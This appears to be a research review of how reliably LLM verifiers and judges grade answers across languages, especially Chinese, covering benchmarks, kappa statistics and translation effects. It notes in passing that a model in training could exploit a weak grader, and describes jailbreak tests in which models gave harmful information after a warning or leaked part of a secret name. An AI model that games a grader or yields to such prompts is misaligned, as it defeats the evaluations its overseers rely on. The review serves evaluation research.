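Liu and colleagues tested xVerify on much harder material. Their benchmark, VerifierBench, draws on more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models. It consists mainly of the responses that two automatic filters left in dispute. In the first filter, three versions of Qwen2.5 graded responses without writing out any reasoning. In the second, the stronger DeepSeek-V3 reasoned before grading, and it graded each remaining response under several prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed went into a training pool for the team's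 own verifier, CompassVerifier. For some datasets, the team added another round with prompts written for that dataset.

People annotated about 5,000 of the responses still in dispute. Most were incorrect, which suggests that the grading models tend to accept too many answers. The team removed near-duplicates and questions without a clear answer, leaving a test set of 2,817 items.

The first filter has a weakness because models from the same family are likely to share some mistakes. If all three versions of Qwen2.5 wrongly accept a Chinese response for the same reason, the filter discards it as easy. VerifierBench would then omit the kind of error that a developer using a Qwen model as a grader needs to know about.

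The human labels are "correct" for 1,092 items, "incorrect" for 1,526 and "invalid" for 199. The invalid label covers responses that break off, repeat endlessly or refuse to answer, as well as items with defective questions or reference answers. Marking a response to a defective question incorrect would count a mistake in the data against the model. Liu and colleagues also worry that a model in training could exploit a grader that misses invalid responses. General-purpose models were poor at spotting repetition and truncation. With all three labels, GPT-4.1 averaged 74.4% accuracy and the largest CompassVerifier averaged 89.4%.

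Liu and colleagues counted invalid items as incorrect for the comparison with xVerify, which has only two verdicts. The VerifierBench figures below are averages over four subject areas.

| Grader | VAR test set | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 96.9% | 79.8% |
| xVerify, 8 billion | 97.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| CompassVerifier, 7 billion | not tested | 87.5% |
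| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | not tested | 90.8% |

Most of the fall from about 97% to about 80% probably comes from the removal of the easy items. GPT-4o, which was not trained on VAR, fell by 20 points, more than either version of xVerify. If xVerify had simply learned the peculiarities of its own dataset, GPT-4o should have fallen less than xVerify did.

The results by answer type fit this explanation. The smallest xVerify correctly graded 95.7% of the multiple-choice items in VerifierBench, but only 64.7% of the short texts and 60.8% of the formulas. Accuracy on unusual formulas or disputed wording will therefore be lower than 97%.

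CompassVerifier had an advantage on this benchmark because its training data came from the same filtering process. Liu and colleagues had also studied why graders went wrong on disputed items and used the patterns they found to generate about a quarter of the model's 96,832 training examples. CompassVerifier's lead was smaller on the hard part of *VerifyBench*, which a different team built. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 88.1% and the 8-billion-parameter xVerify scored 83.2%, a gap of about 5 points instead of 7.

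### When the prompt had to be in Chinese

While labeling the responses for VerifierBench, Liu and colleagues could not find a single prompt that let DeepSeek-V3 mark every dataset reliably, so they wrote the special Chinese prompts for *Chinese SimpleQA*. DeepSeek-V3 comes from a Chinese company and reads Chinese well, so poor Chinese is unlikely to explain the problem.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the language of the prompts. Liu and colleagues give no before-and-after figures. They also tailored the new prompts to the dataset, so clearer instructions on matters such as alternative names could have helped as much as the switch to Chinese.

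xVerify's results suggest that a trained verifier can manage without Chinese prompts. Its prompt is always in English, and 270 of the 1,157 short answers in the VAR test set come from *Chinese SimpleQA*. The smallest version made 29 mistakes on all the short answers together. Even if every one of them had been on *Chinese SimpleQA*, it would have marked 89% of those responses correctly. A general-purpose model like DeepSeek-V3 depends on its prompt to tell it what counts as a match, whereas xVerify had already seen nearly 2,000 marked responses from this dataset in training. It might do worse on Chinese facts from a source it had never seen.

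VerifierBench can't answer this question, because its test set contains nothing from *Chinese SimpleQA*, although the original 1.3 million responses did. Two of the test set's sources are known to include Chinese questions: GaokaoBench, which draws on China's college entrance exam and supplied 201 items, and OlympiadBench, which is in both languages and supplied 345. Even if all these items were in Chinese, they would be only 19% of the test set. Liu and colleagues report results by subject, answer type and label, but not by language.

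Later work has not clearly filled this gap. *SCI-Verifier*, a verifier for scientific answers, is meant to cover more disciplines than earlier verifiers and rely less on handmade rules and prompts. The paper does not list language among the earlier verifiers' shortcomings.

*HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, does compare a grader with people language by language, although the grader is a judge scoring open-ended answers and not a verifier. Medical experts and the judge scored the same responses from 1 to 5 on several criteria. These are the average scores for agreement with the reference answer:

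| Language | Experts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.24 | 3.62 |
| Japanese | 4.76 | 3.71 |
| Thai | 3.64 | 3.62 |

The judge's averages were almost the same in all three languages, while the experts' averages differed by more than a point. The judge may have missed real differences in quality, or the experts for each language may have applied different standards. Either way, the judge agreed with the experts more in some languages than in others, even with a reference answer. The comparison did not include English, so it can't show whether the judge is harsher on Chinese answers than on English ones.

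## The case that judges are unreliable across languages

The quickest way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with existing human marks, which are easiest to find in English. Some researchers object that this validates the judge only for English. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* gives an example from 2023, when Boughorbel and Hawasly translated MT-Bench, a set of English conversation tasks, into Arabic and had GPT-4 mark the responses. They relied on earlier evidence that GPT-4 agreed with people about 85% of the time in English, and did not compare any of the Arabic verdicts with human ones.

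A model's ability to write in a language does not predict how reliably it judges in that language, according to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026). A model that writes fluent Arabic or Chinese could still miss a mistake that it would catch in English, or apply a stricter standard. Chung and Freienthal (2026) found in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* that judges did not transfer reliably even among Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, which are related languages.

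The survey and *Prompting Strategy Effects* cite the same experiment, in which Fu and Liu found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 between a judge's verdicts in different languages.

### Fu and Liu's consistency experiment

Fu and Liu tested five models as judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B, a model trained specifically for multilingual use. They used five datasets of parallel items that together cover 25 languages, and all five datasets include Chinese.

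Fu and Liu had the judges mark the known correct answer to each item, so a perfect judge would accept every item in every language. The instructions were in English. The judges had no separate reference answer, so their task was harder than a verifier's. For the mathematics problems, for example, they saw only the question and the answer they were marking.

The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five judges when they marked answers "correct" or "incorrect".

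| Dataset | What the judge marks | Items per language | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | Answers to questions about a passage | 1,191 | 79.0–97.7% | 0.07–0.37 |
| MGSM | Answers to school mathematics problems | 250 | 56.3–85.0% | 0.10–0.26 |
| WMT23 | Translations | 196 | 53.6–94.2% | 0.08–0.17 |
| XDailyDialog | The next line of a conversation | 996 | 74.5–86.9% | 0.21–0.38 |
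| WikiLingua | Summaries | 142 | 56.1–89.9% | 0.17–0.54 |

The simple average of the 25 kappas behind these ranges is 0.24, slightly below the stated 0.3. When the judges instead gave grades from 1 to 5, the average was 0.17. Fu and Liu suggest that a longer scale gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. Fleiss' kappa also doesn't account for the distance between grades, so a 4 in Chinese and a 5 in English count as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5.

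Fu and Liu also measured how well the verdicts in each language agreed with those in English, but they show the Chinese values only as points on charts. The results they state for other languages include kappas between 0.30 and 0.61 for Spanish and German on XQuAD, and a kappa of 0.002 for Llama in Telugu on the mathematics problems. The closest figures for Chinese come from XDailyDialog, which has only English, Italian, Chinese and German. GPT-4o's kappa there was 0.37.

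Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Fu and Liu compared versions of Qwen-2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the 14-billion version had a higher kappa on the translations than the 72-billion version. The largest Aya-Expanse model did better than the smaller ones, but only slightly on translations.

They also concluded that multilingual training does not directly improve consistency, because Aya-Expanse did not clearly outperform the general-purpose models. This evidence is weak because it comes from only one multilingual model, which differs from the others in much more than its training languages. Aya-Expanse's yes-or-no kappas average 0.27, the same as those of Qwen-2.5-72B, which has more than twice as many parameters.

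### Why a consistent judge can have a low kappa

Every answer in this experiment was correct, so a good judge says "correct" nearly all the time. Kappa is very harsh in that situation.

Suppose a judge marks 100 correct answers in Chinese and the same 100 in English. It accepts 95 in both languages and rejects 1 in both. It accepts 2 more only in Chinese and another 2 only in English. It has therefore accepted 97 in each language, and its verdicts agree on 96 of the 100 items. Two markers who each accepted 97% of the answers at random would agree on 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418 of them. This gives

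kappa = (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = 0.31

A judge can be right 97% of the time in both languages, change its verdict between them on only 4 items in 100, and still have the low kappa that Fu and Liu present as a sign of unreliability. If half the answers had been wrong and the judge had accepted half of all the answers in each language, the same 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92.

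Statisticians have long known about this effect. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) discusses it for Cohen's kappa and recommends Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and would be about 0.96 in the example above. Switching to Fleiss' kappa doesn't help, because all measures of this type share the problem, according to *Measuring agreement among several raters*.

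Fu and Liu don't report raw agreement, so the agreement column below is calculated from the other two. It gives the average share of items on which a judge gave the same verdict in two languages. The calculation is possible because every answer was correct, which means a judge's accuracy is also the share of answers it accepted, and that share determines the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge and dataset | Answers accepted | Implied agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
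|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, XQuAD | 97.7% | 96% | 0.14 |
| Aya-Expanse, XQuAD | 96.9% | 96% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, XQuAD | 92.0% | 91% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, WikiLingua | 65.6% | 79% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3, MGSM | 64.3% | 59% | 0.10 |

Aya-Expanse's results on XQuAD match the worked example almost exactly. The judge with the highest kappa in the experiment, 0.54, gave different verdicts in two languages on about a fifth of the summaries. GPT-3.5 gave different verdicts on only 4% of the XQuAD answers, yet its kappa was 0.14.

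This may also explain a result that surprised Fu and Liu. GPT-4o usually had the highest kappa but often not the highest accuracy, and they suggested it might apply stricter standards. On XQuAD, GPT-3.5 accepted more of the correct answers than GPT-4o, and its judgments agreed with each other more often. Its kappa was lower because it rejected so few answers. Kappa is therefore a poor test of whether larger models are more consistent. If a larger model rejects fewer correct answers, its chance agreement rises and its kappa can fall.

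### What remains of the finding

A low kappa is still informative. In the worked example, the judge rejected three answers in each language, but only one in both. Its mistakes in English are therefore a poor guide to its mistakes in Chinese, and someone who reviewed only the English rejections would miss two of the three Chinese ones.

The objection is also much weaker for the datasets on which the judges accepted fewer answers. On the mathematics problems, the judges gave different verdicts in two languages on between 20% (GPT-4o) and 41% (Llama-3.3) of the items. Llama's verdicts agreed 59% of the time, compared with the 54% expected by chance. All of the answers were correct, so whenever two verdicts differed, at least one was wrong.

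Some of that inconsistency comes from Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, which are also in the mathematics set. XDailyDialog has no languages like these, but the judges' verdicts still differed between two languages on 14% to 29% of its items. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it asks whether the next line of a conversation is "correct" when many different lines would be reasonable. Without a clear standard, a judge might give different verdicts on the same Chinese item if it graded it twice, and Fleiss' kappa across languages can't separate that inconsistency from an effect of language.

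The experiment also tests for only one kind of mistake, rejecting a correct answer. Fu and Liu acknowledge that they left out incorrect answers because parallel ones are hard to obtain. A judge that accepted everything would therefore have perfect accuracy. The results also don't show how often a judge accepts a wrong answer in Chinese that it would reject in English, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

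### Tests with right and wrong answers

Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, dealt with the imbalance by pairing each item with either its correct answer or an incorrect one, with equal probability. They still report low kappas. On XStoryCloze, a test of story endings, GPT-4.1 had 94.6% accuracy but a kappa of 0.29.

These two numbers are hard to reconcile. A judge that is right 94.6% of the time on average across the languages is wrong on 5.4% of the items in a typical language. Its verdicts in two such languages can differ on at most 10.8% of the items, even if its mistakes never coincide. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that would put kappa at about 0.78 or higher. Fu and Lu may have calculated kappa on something other than the verdicts, such as whether each verdict was right, which would bring back the imbalance. Their results are therefore not good evidence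 that judges remain inconsistent on balanced items.

A later experiment, from a team that includes both Fu and Liu, is easier to interpret. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) uses 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages. The judges graded two answers to each question separately, one correct and one wrong, and the two answers were the same options in every language. The judges were GPT-6.1, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and Jev, a cheaper kind of model that returns the probability of each verdict instead of writing text.

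| Judge | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in English | Fleiss' kappa, 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 96.8% | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 91.5% | 93.6% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 89.9% | 0.63 |

With 622 verdicts per language, GPT-6.1 made about three more mistakes in Chinese than in English, and Qwen made about 26 more.

These kappas could be so much higher than 0.3 because the judges are newer, because half the answers here are wrong, or both. A rough calculation suggests that both matter. Qwen's accuracy averaged 82.9% over the 23 languages, and its kappa implies that its verdicts in two languages differed on about 18% of the items. If those rates also held for the correct answers alone, its kappa on them would be about 0.35, close to Fu and Liu's average. The same calculation for GPT-6.1 gives about 0.67. So the balance of answers explains much of Qwen's higher kappa, but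 GPT-6.1 would look far more consistent than the earlier judges under either design.

The wrong answers also exposed mistakes that the 2025 experiment could not detect. When Jev judged an answer correctly in English but incorrectly in another language, its mistake was more often to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Qwen more often rejected right answers in such cases.

Multiple-choice questions are a favorable case, however, because the judge is given all four options and exactly one is right. Results on summaries were more erratic. Liu, Fan and Fu also tested the same judges on two tasks using METAL, a set of summaries labeled by three human annotators. The first task was to detect whether a summary contained anything its source article did not support. GPT-6.1's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad summaries) was 91.2% in Chinese and 76.9% in English.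 The second task was to rate the quality of the summaries on a three-level scale. GPT-6.1's F1, averaged over the levels, was 48.1% in Chinese and 64.9% in English.

Jev and Qwen also did better in Chinese on the first task and worse on the second. The set has only 968 summaries in ten languages, and the Chinese and English ones are not parallel, so these gaps may not be due to language. But a developer who checked GPT-6.1 only on the English summaries would have underestimated it on one Chinese task and overestimated it on the other. This supports the original objection better than a low kappa does.

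### How often researchers check their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* looked at whether researchers make such checks. It searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing, as of November 2025 and found 650 papers about language models as judges. Only 49 of these also contained a word such as "multilingual" or "low-resource" (having little data for training models), and 33 of the 49 actually used a language model to evaluate outputs in such a setting.

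Despite the small number, the other papers were not necessarily all about English. A study of judges in Chinese alone would match the search only if its title or abstract used one of those words, and the survey states that it did not search for the names of languages.

Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human judgments or established correct labels in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, including Fu and Liu's, and eight made no direct check. The survey's detailed table also records which languages the 23 comparisons covered:

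| Languages in which the paper checked its judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| All the languages it used | 15 |
| Some of them | 3 |
| English only | 2 |
| Not stated, with one combined result | 3 |

These counts don't support the survey's conclusion that validation is "still mostly done for English only". Even excluding the two single-language papers, one on Romanian and one on Turkish, 13 multilingual papers checked every language they used. The counts better support the survey's argument that checks are missing where they are needed most, since three of the eight papers with no direct check used judges on low-resource languages, such as Nepali and Yoruba.

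A check can also cover every language without reporting how well the judge did in each. Besides the three papers that don't name the languages behind their combined result, a study of exam grading by Dinh and colleagues reports a single correlation with expert grades, 0.948, for English and German together. A judge could reach a correlation that high while doing noticeably worse in one of the two languages.

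Fourteen of the 33 papers include Chinese. Six of these compared the judge with people in all their languages, including Chinese. Three checked only a subset, and the survey's table does not show whether it included Chinese. The other five did not compare any Chinese verdicts with human ones. These five include the survey's only two papers that checked English alone. Mendonca and colleagues built a judge of dialogue coherence in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only on an existing English benchmark. Ellinger and Groh used GPT-4.1 to assess how models handled ambiguous references in five languages. GPT-4.1 matched human labels 98% of the time, but all the labels were for English.

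Studies that did check Chinese had mixed results. Forde and colleagues found that automatic scores for summaries followed human preferences more closely in English than in Chinese or Indonesian. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 mostly agreed with people in languages with plenty of data, but was less reliable in languages with little data or a non-Latin script. Chinese has plenty of data and a non-Latin script, so this result doesn't show how well GPT-4 judged it.

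### Safety judgments in Mandarin

Government safety institutes have also directly compared a judge's grades with people's. In 2025, institutes and agencies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

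The prompts dealt with privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. A third model acted as the judge and decided whether each response was acceptable. People then assessed the responses in their own languages. The judge and the human annotators disagreed at the following rates:

| Language | Disagreement |
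|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili | 5% or less |

The rate for Mandarin was more than twice the rate for English. These are plain percentages, so the problem with kappa doesn't arise. The responses also included unacceptable ones that the judge should have rejected.

The most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, which the judge often accepted. In one prompt, the writer asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what such a test requires. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human annotator considered it an endorsement. This mistake occurred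 in English as well as Chinese.

Jailbreaking prompts produced the most disagreements in all the other languages in which the institutes used them. In one Mandarin case, a model that was supposed to keep a user's name secret revealed the name's first letter. The judge rated this acceptable, but the human annotator did not.

Some of the gap may come from the human annotators. Most languages had few of them, and they sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. When a response unintentionally repeated a password from the prompt, the annotator for Chinese counted the attack as successful and the annotator for English did not. A judge that treated both responses the same way would therefore disagree with the annotator in only one of the languages.

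The responses also differed, because each model wrote a new one in each language. If a model gave more half-refusals in Mandarin than in English, the judge had more difficult cases to mark in Mandarin. Vij and colleagues based most results on a single run, and some languages had only part of the prompts. These limits may explain why Kiswahili, with far less training data than Japanese, had a much lower rate. The 10.6% is good evidence that this judge needed human supervision in Mandarin, but it doesn't show how much of the difference from English was due to how the judge handled the language.

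A later joint test asked judges to assess agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. According to the UK AI Security Institute, one judge disagreed with people in about 23% of cases and another in about 28%, on average across languages. Both rates are higher than any in the earlier test, perhaps because a judge has to follow a series of actions and notice where they conflict. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the people.

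## Whether the language of an answer changes the verdict

Other experiments translate a fixed set of answers and change as little else as possible, whereas in the joint safety tests models wrote new responses in each language. These experiments can reveal two separate faults. A judge is unstable if its verdict changes when the whole comparison is translated. It has a language preference if, when comparing an English answer with a Chinese one, it favours one because of its language.

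Instability under translation and a preference for English are separate faults, and a judge can have either one alone. When both answers are in Chinese, a verdict that changes after translation shows only instability, because there is no English answer to favor. A judge that chose the English answer in every mixed-language pair could still be perfectly stable whenever both answers were in the same language.

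### One comparison in three versions

Yin's Judge-LS tests for both faults. It starts from LLMBar, a set of 419 English instructions, each with two responses and a label for the one that follows the instruction better. 100 of the items are natural, and 319 come from adversarial subsets meant to mislead a judge.

GPT-4.1 Mini produced a Chinese version and a language-switched version of every item. Four judges, including GPT-4.1 Mini, compared the two responses in each version and in both orders. Each judge also compared the better response in English with its Chinese translation, again in both orders. The judges each gave eight verdicts per item, for a total of 13,408. The prompt allowed ties and included an instruction not to favor a language.

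The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the label, counting ties as wrong, and the share that flipped when the comparison moved from English to another version.

| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, switched | Flips, Chinese | Flips, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
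| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 11.1% | 10.7% |

All four judges were most accurate in English, including DeepSeek, which comes from a Chinese company. Verdicts changed between languages about as often on the easy, natural items as on the adversarial ones. The judges averaged 92.7% accuracy on the natural items in English (with half credit for ties), but 12.9% of their verdicts on these items changed in Chinese, compared with 11.1% to 16.5% on the four adversarial subsets.

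### Changed verdicts and lost accuracy

The flip rates are two to four times as large as the losses in accuracy because some of the changes correct a mistake. GPT-4.1 Mini gave 838 verdicts in each language and was right on 653 in English and 601 in Chinese, a net loss of 52. But 118 of its verdicts changed between right and wrong, so 85 must have gone from right in English to wrong in Chinese, and 33 from wrong to right.

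The same calculation works for the other judges:

| Judge | Right in English, wrong in Chinese | Wrong in English, right in Chinese | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 10.1% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.8% | 3.8% | 3.0% |

A developer who averages thousands of verdicts into one score will mainly notice the net loss. For a developer who uses each verdict to keep or discard a training example, every changed verdict matters, and with GPT-4.1 Mini about one in seven changes.

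For every judge, switching to Chinese turned roughly twice as many verdicts from right to wrong as from wrong to right. If the switch had only changed close calls at random, the two numbers should have been about equal. In Yin's significance tests, the probability of such an imbalance arising by chance is about 1% for DeepSeek and far lower for the other judges. The tests treat the two answer orders of an item as independent evidence, which they are not, so the result for DeepSeek is less certain than the 1% suggests.

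### Answer order, repeated runs and translation

Judges also change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to language, such as the order of the answers. When Yin swapped the two responses in English, the judges chose a different winner on 12.1% of the items on average. Translation into Chinese changed 12.7% of their verdicts on average, about as many as swapping the answers did.

The effect of answer order also varies with language. Swapping the order of the responses changed 14.9% of the verdicts in Chinese and 18.1% in language-switched text. Gemini was the most affected, going from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in switched text. Developers can deal with answer order by running both orders and combining the verdicts, but accuracy is still lower in Chinese in Yin's figures, which already include both orders.

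A third possible cause is that a judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. Yin set the judges' temperature to 0, which reduces this variation by making a model choose its most likely next word, but does not report repeated runs, so we don't know how many of the flips would have occurred without translation.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, did include repeated runs, but they tested Korean instead of Chinese. They wrote rules for how a helper should behave in a support conversation, such as asking about the client's situation before giving advice. Six judges decided whether the helper had followed or violated each rule, or whether the rule did not apply. The conversation stayed the same, while the rule and the instructions were in either Korean or English.

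Han and Kim report Fleiss' kappa for repeated runs. This value can be used to calculate the maximum rate at which two identical requests produced different verdicts. With three possible verdicts, chance agreement is at least one third, so the rate of disagreement is at most (1 − kappa) × 2/3.

| Judge | Kappa, repeated runs | Disagreement between repeats, at most | Flips between Korean and English rules |
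|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.971 | 1.9% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.951 | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.937 | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.896 | 6.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.855 | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.738 | 17.5% | 20.9% |

For the Claude and Gemini models, changing the language altered at least twice as many verdicts as repeating the request. For the two GPT models, random variation could account for most of the flips. The repeats covered only 36 cases, so these limits are approximate. Yin's test also included Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a flip rate of 14.2%. If its verdicts are about as steady on LLMBar as they were in the repeats, random variation explains no more than half of that rate.

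The judges in this experiment are sensitive to wording in general, not only to language. When Han and Kim rewrote a positive rule as a negative one with the same meaning, the judges changed 12.1% of their verdicts in English and 14.1% in Korean. Changing the language of a positive rule changed 10.8% of verdicts.

Fu and Lu compared repeated verdicts in one language with verdicts in several languages on XCOPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. They counted an item as solved if any of its verdicts was right. Repeats in the same language soon stopped adding solved items, but additional languages kept adding more. This is further evidence that verdicts vary more across languages than across repeats. It doesn't show that the additional verdicts were any better, because a judge with only two possible answers will eventually be right if its answer keeps changing. A small Qwen model's majority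 vote across languages was right on only 49.0% of the XCOPA items, compared with 58.6% for its single verdicts.

The translations could also have caused some of Yin's flips, if GPT-4.1 Mini corrected errors in weaker responses despite the instruction to preserve them. A program flagged 19 of the 419 items because the text had become much shorter or the numbers had changed. Without these items, the flip rates from English to Chinese were still between 9.8% and 13.8%. But a program like this can't detect a change in meaning, and no bilingual person reviewed the full set.

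The pattern of losses suggests that reversed labels are not the main cause. They would lower an accurate judge's score more than a weak one's, because the accurate judge would more often choose the answer that the label now wrongly rejects. DeepSeek, the most accurate judge, should then have lost the most, but it lost only half as much as GPT-4.1 Mini. Awkward Chinese could instead have made two responses harder to tell apart, and this may have affected the weaker judges more.

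### Newer judges

The judges in Judge-LS were small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones change their verdicts less between languages. The clearest evidence comes from the exam questions that Liu, Fan and Fu used in 23 languages. Averaged over the 22 languages other than English, GPT-6.1's verdict differed from its English verdict on 2.2% of the answers, compared with 6.6% for Jev and 14.3% for Qwen3.8-27B.

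Liu, Fan and Fu show the Chinese rates only on a chart, but the accuracy figures set an upper limit on them. The judges could say only yes or no, so whenever two verdicts on the same answer differ, one of them is wrong. The flip rate therefore can't exceed the sum of the error rates in the two languages. For GPT-6.1, these are 3.2% in Chinese and 2.7% in English, so its flip rate is at most 5.9%. Every judge in Yin's test had a higher flip rate than that. Part of the improvement may come from the easier multiple-choice task.

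In another test by the same team, the judges did not always do best in English. They had to pick the better response in each pair from MENLO, a collection of responses that people rated in 47 language varieties. GPT-6.1's choices matched the human ratings on 69.8% of the pairs from mainland China and 69.6% of those in American English. Jev's matched on 73.9% and 66.3%, respectively. The English advantage in Yin's test therefore does not necessarily carry over to responses first written for Chinese readers. These results don't show that either judge is better at Chinese, because the Chinese and English pairs are not translations of each other and each variety has only about 110 pairs on average.

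The effect of language also depends on the judge. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026), six models scored the same software from 0 to 100 with prompts in eight languages. GPT-4o gave the highest average score in English, Chinese and Turkish, and Gemini gave the highest in the other five. GPT-4o scored the software about 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 did in English, but 11 points lower in Spanish. A correction for language that worked for one of these judges would therefore not work for another.

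### An English answer against a Chinese one

In Yin's other test, a judge compares a response with a translation of it. The right verdict is a tie, and the judges usually gave one, so the test doesn't support the idea that they prefer English answers, despite their lower accuracy in Chinese.

| Judge | English preferred | Chinese preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.7% | 3.7% | 95.6% |
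| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.6% | 15.0% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 4.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.7% | 1.8% | 97.5% |

When a judge did choose, it chose Chinese more often. Most of these choices came from Claude, which preferred Chinese 126 times and English 22 times. GPT-4.1 Mini also clearly favored Chinese, 31 to 6. The differences for DeepSeek (15 to 6) and Gemini (36 to 26) are small enough to be chance. So two of the four judges show some preference for Chinese, and none shows one for English.

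Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested seven judges on MMMLU, the professionally translated exam questions, in English and 14 other languages. They removed any question with an option that contained no text in the relevant language, such as a formula, which left 11,478 questions per language. For each question, the judges had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. The prompt included an instruction to disregard the language of the answers.

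When both answers were in the same language, the judges did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones, and worst in Swahili and Yoruba. They did worse in Chinese than in Italian, although models have far more Chinese text to learn from. This agrees with Yin's finding that accuracy falls in Chinese, but translation errors may again contribute to the drop. Yeom and colleagues found major defects in 2 of the 24 English MMMLU questions they checked, but in as many as 10 of 24 in Chinese and Hindi.

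For the mixed pairs, Zhou and colleagues varied the language of the question as well as that of the right answer. With Chinese as the other language, the combinations were as follows:

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | Chinese |
| English | Chinese | English |
| Chinese | English | Chinese |
| Chinese | Chinese | English |

A judge's preference for English is measured as its accuracy when the right answer is in English minus its accuracy when the right answer is in the other language. If a judge is right on 90 of 100 pairs when the English answer is right and on 80 of 100 when the Chinese answer is right, its preference for English is 10 points. This judge chooses the English answer 90 times in the first group and 20 times in the second, or 55% of the time overall, although the English answer is right in only half the pairs.

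Most judges favored English answers when the question was in English, but they differed when it was in the other language. Aya-Expanse-32B still chose English too often for almost every language, while M-Prometheus-14B, which was trained as a multilingual judge, almost always favored answers in the language of the question. Some of the apparent preference for English may therefore be a preference for answers in the same language as the question. But averaging over both question languages removes this advantage, and the result still favored English in most cases. GPT-5.1 saw the mixed-language pairs in only one order because of the cost, so its results may partly reflect the position of the answers.

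Zhou and colleagues also conclude that when both answers are in the same language, the language of the answers matters more than that of the question. This result needs checking, because their printed formulas for the two effects are the reverse of their description. If they calculated the effects from those formulas, the language of the question mattered more. Their formulas for pairs of answers in different languages match the description.

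When both the question and the answers were translated, accuracy fell least in mathematics and engineering and most in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. The team had already removed questions with purely numerical options, so those can't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to cultural and social content. Another possibility is that a sentence about economics is harder to translate exactly than one about an equation.

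### Is it the language or the familiarity?

Judges tend to prefer text that they find predictable, so an English answer might win because it is more familiar to the model, not because it is in English. Zhou and colleagues tested this with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given everything before it. An answer that is easy for the model to predict has low perplexity.

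The judges slightly favoured the answer with lower perplexity. The correlation between the difference in perplexity and the strength of the preference was between −0.3 and −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. In the Chinese comparisons, M-Prometheus was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one, even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

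Zhou and colleagues tested how much better they could predict a judge's preference by using an answer's language as well as its perplexity. Adding the language helped most for Yoruba and other languages with little training data, and much less for Chinese. So there is some preference against Chinese answers that familiarity doesn't explain, but it has little influence on the typical verdict. To measure perplexity, the team had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style, and they acknowledge that errors in the rewriting could make the language seem more important than it is.

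### Why the two tests disagree

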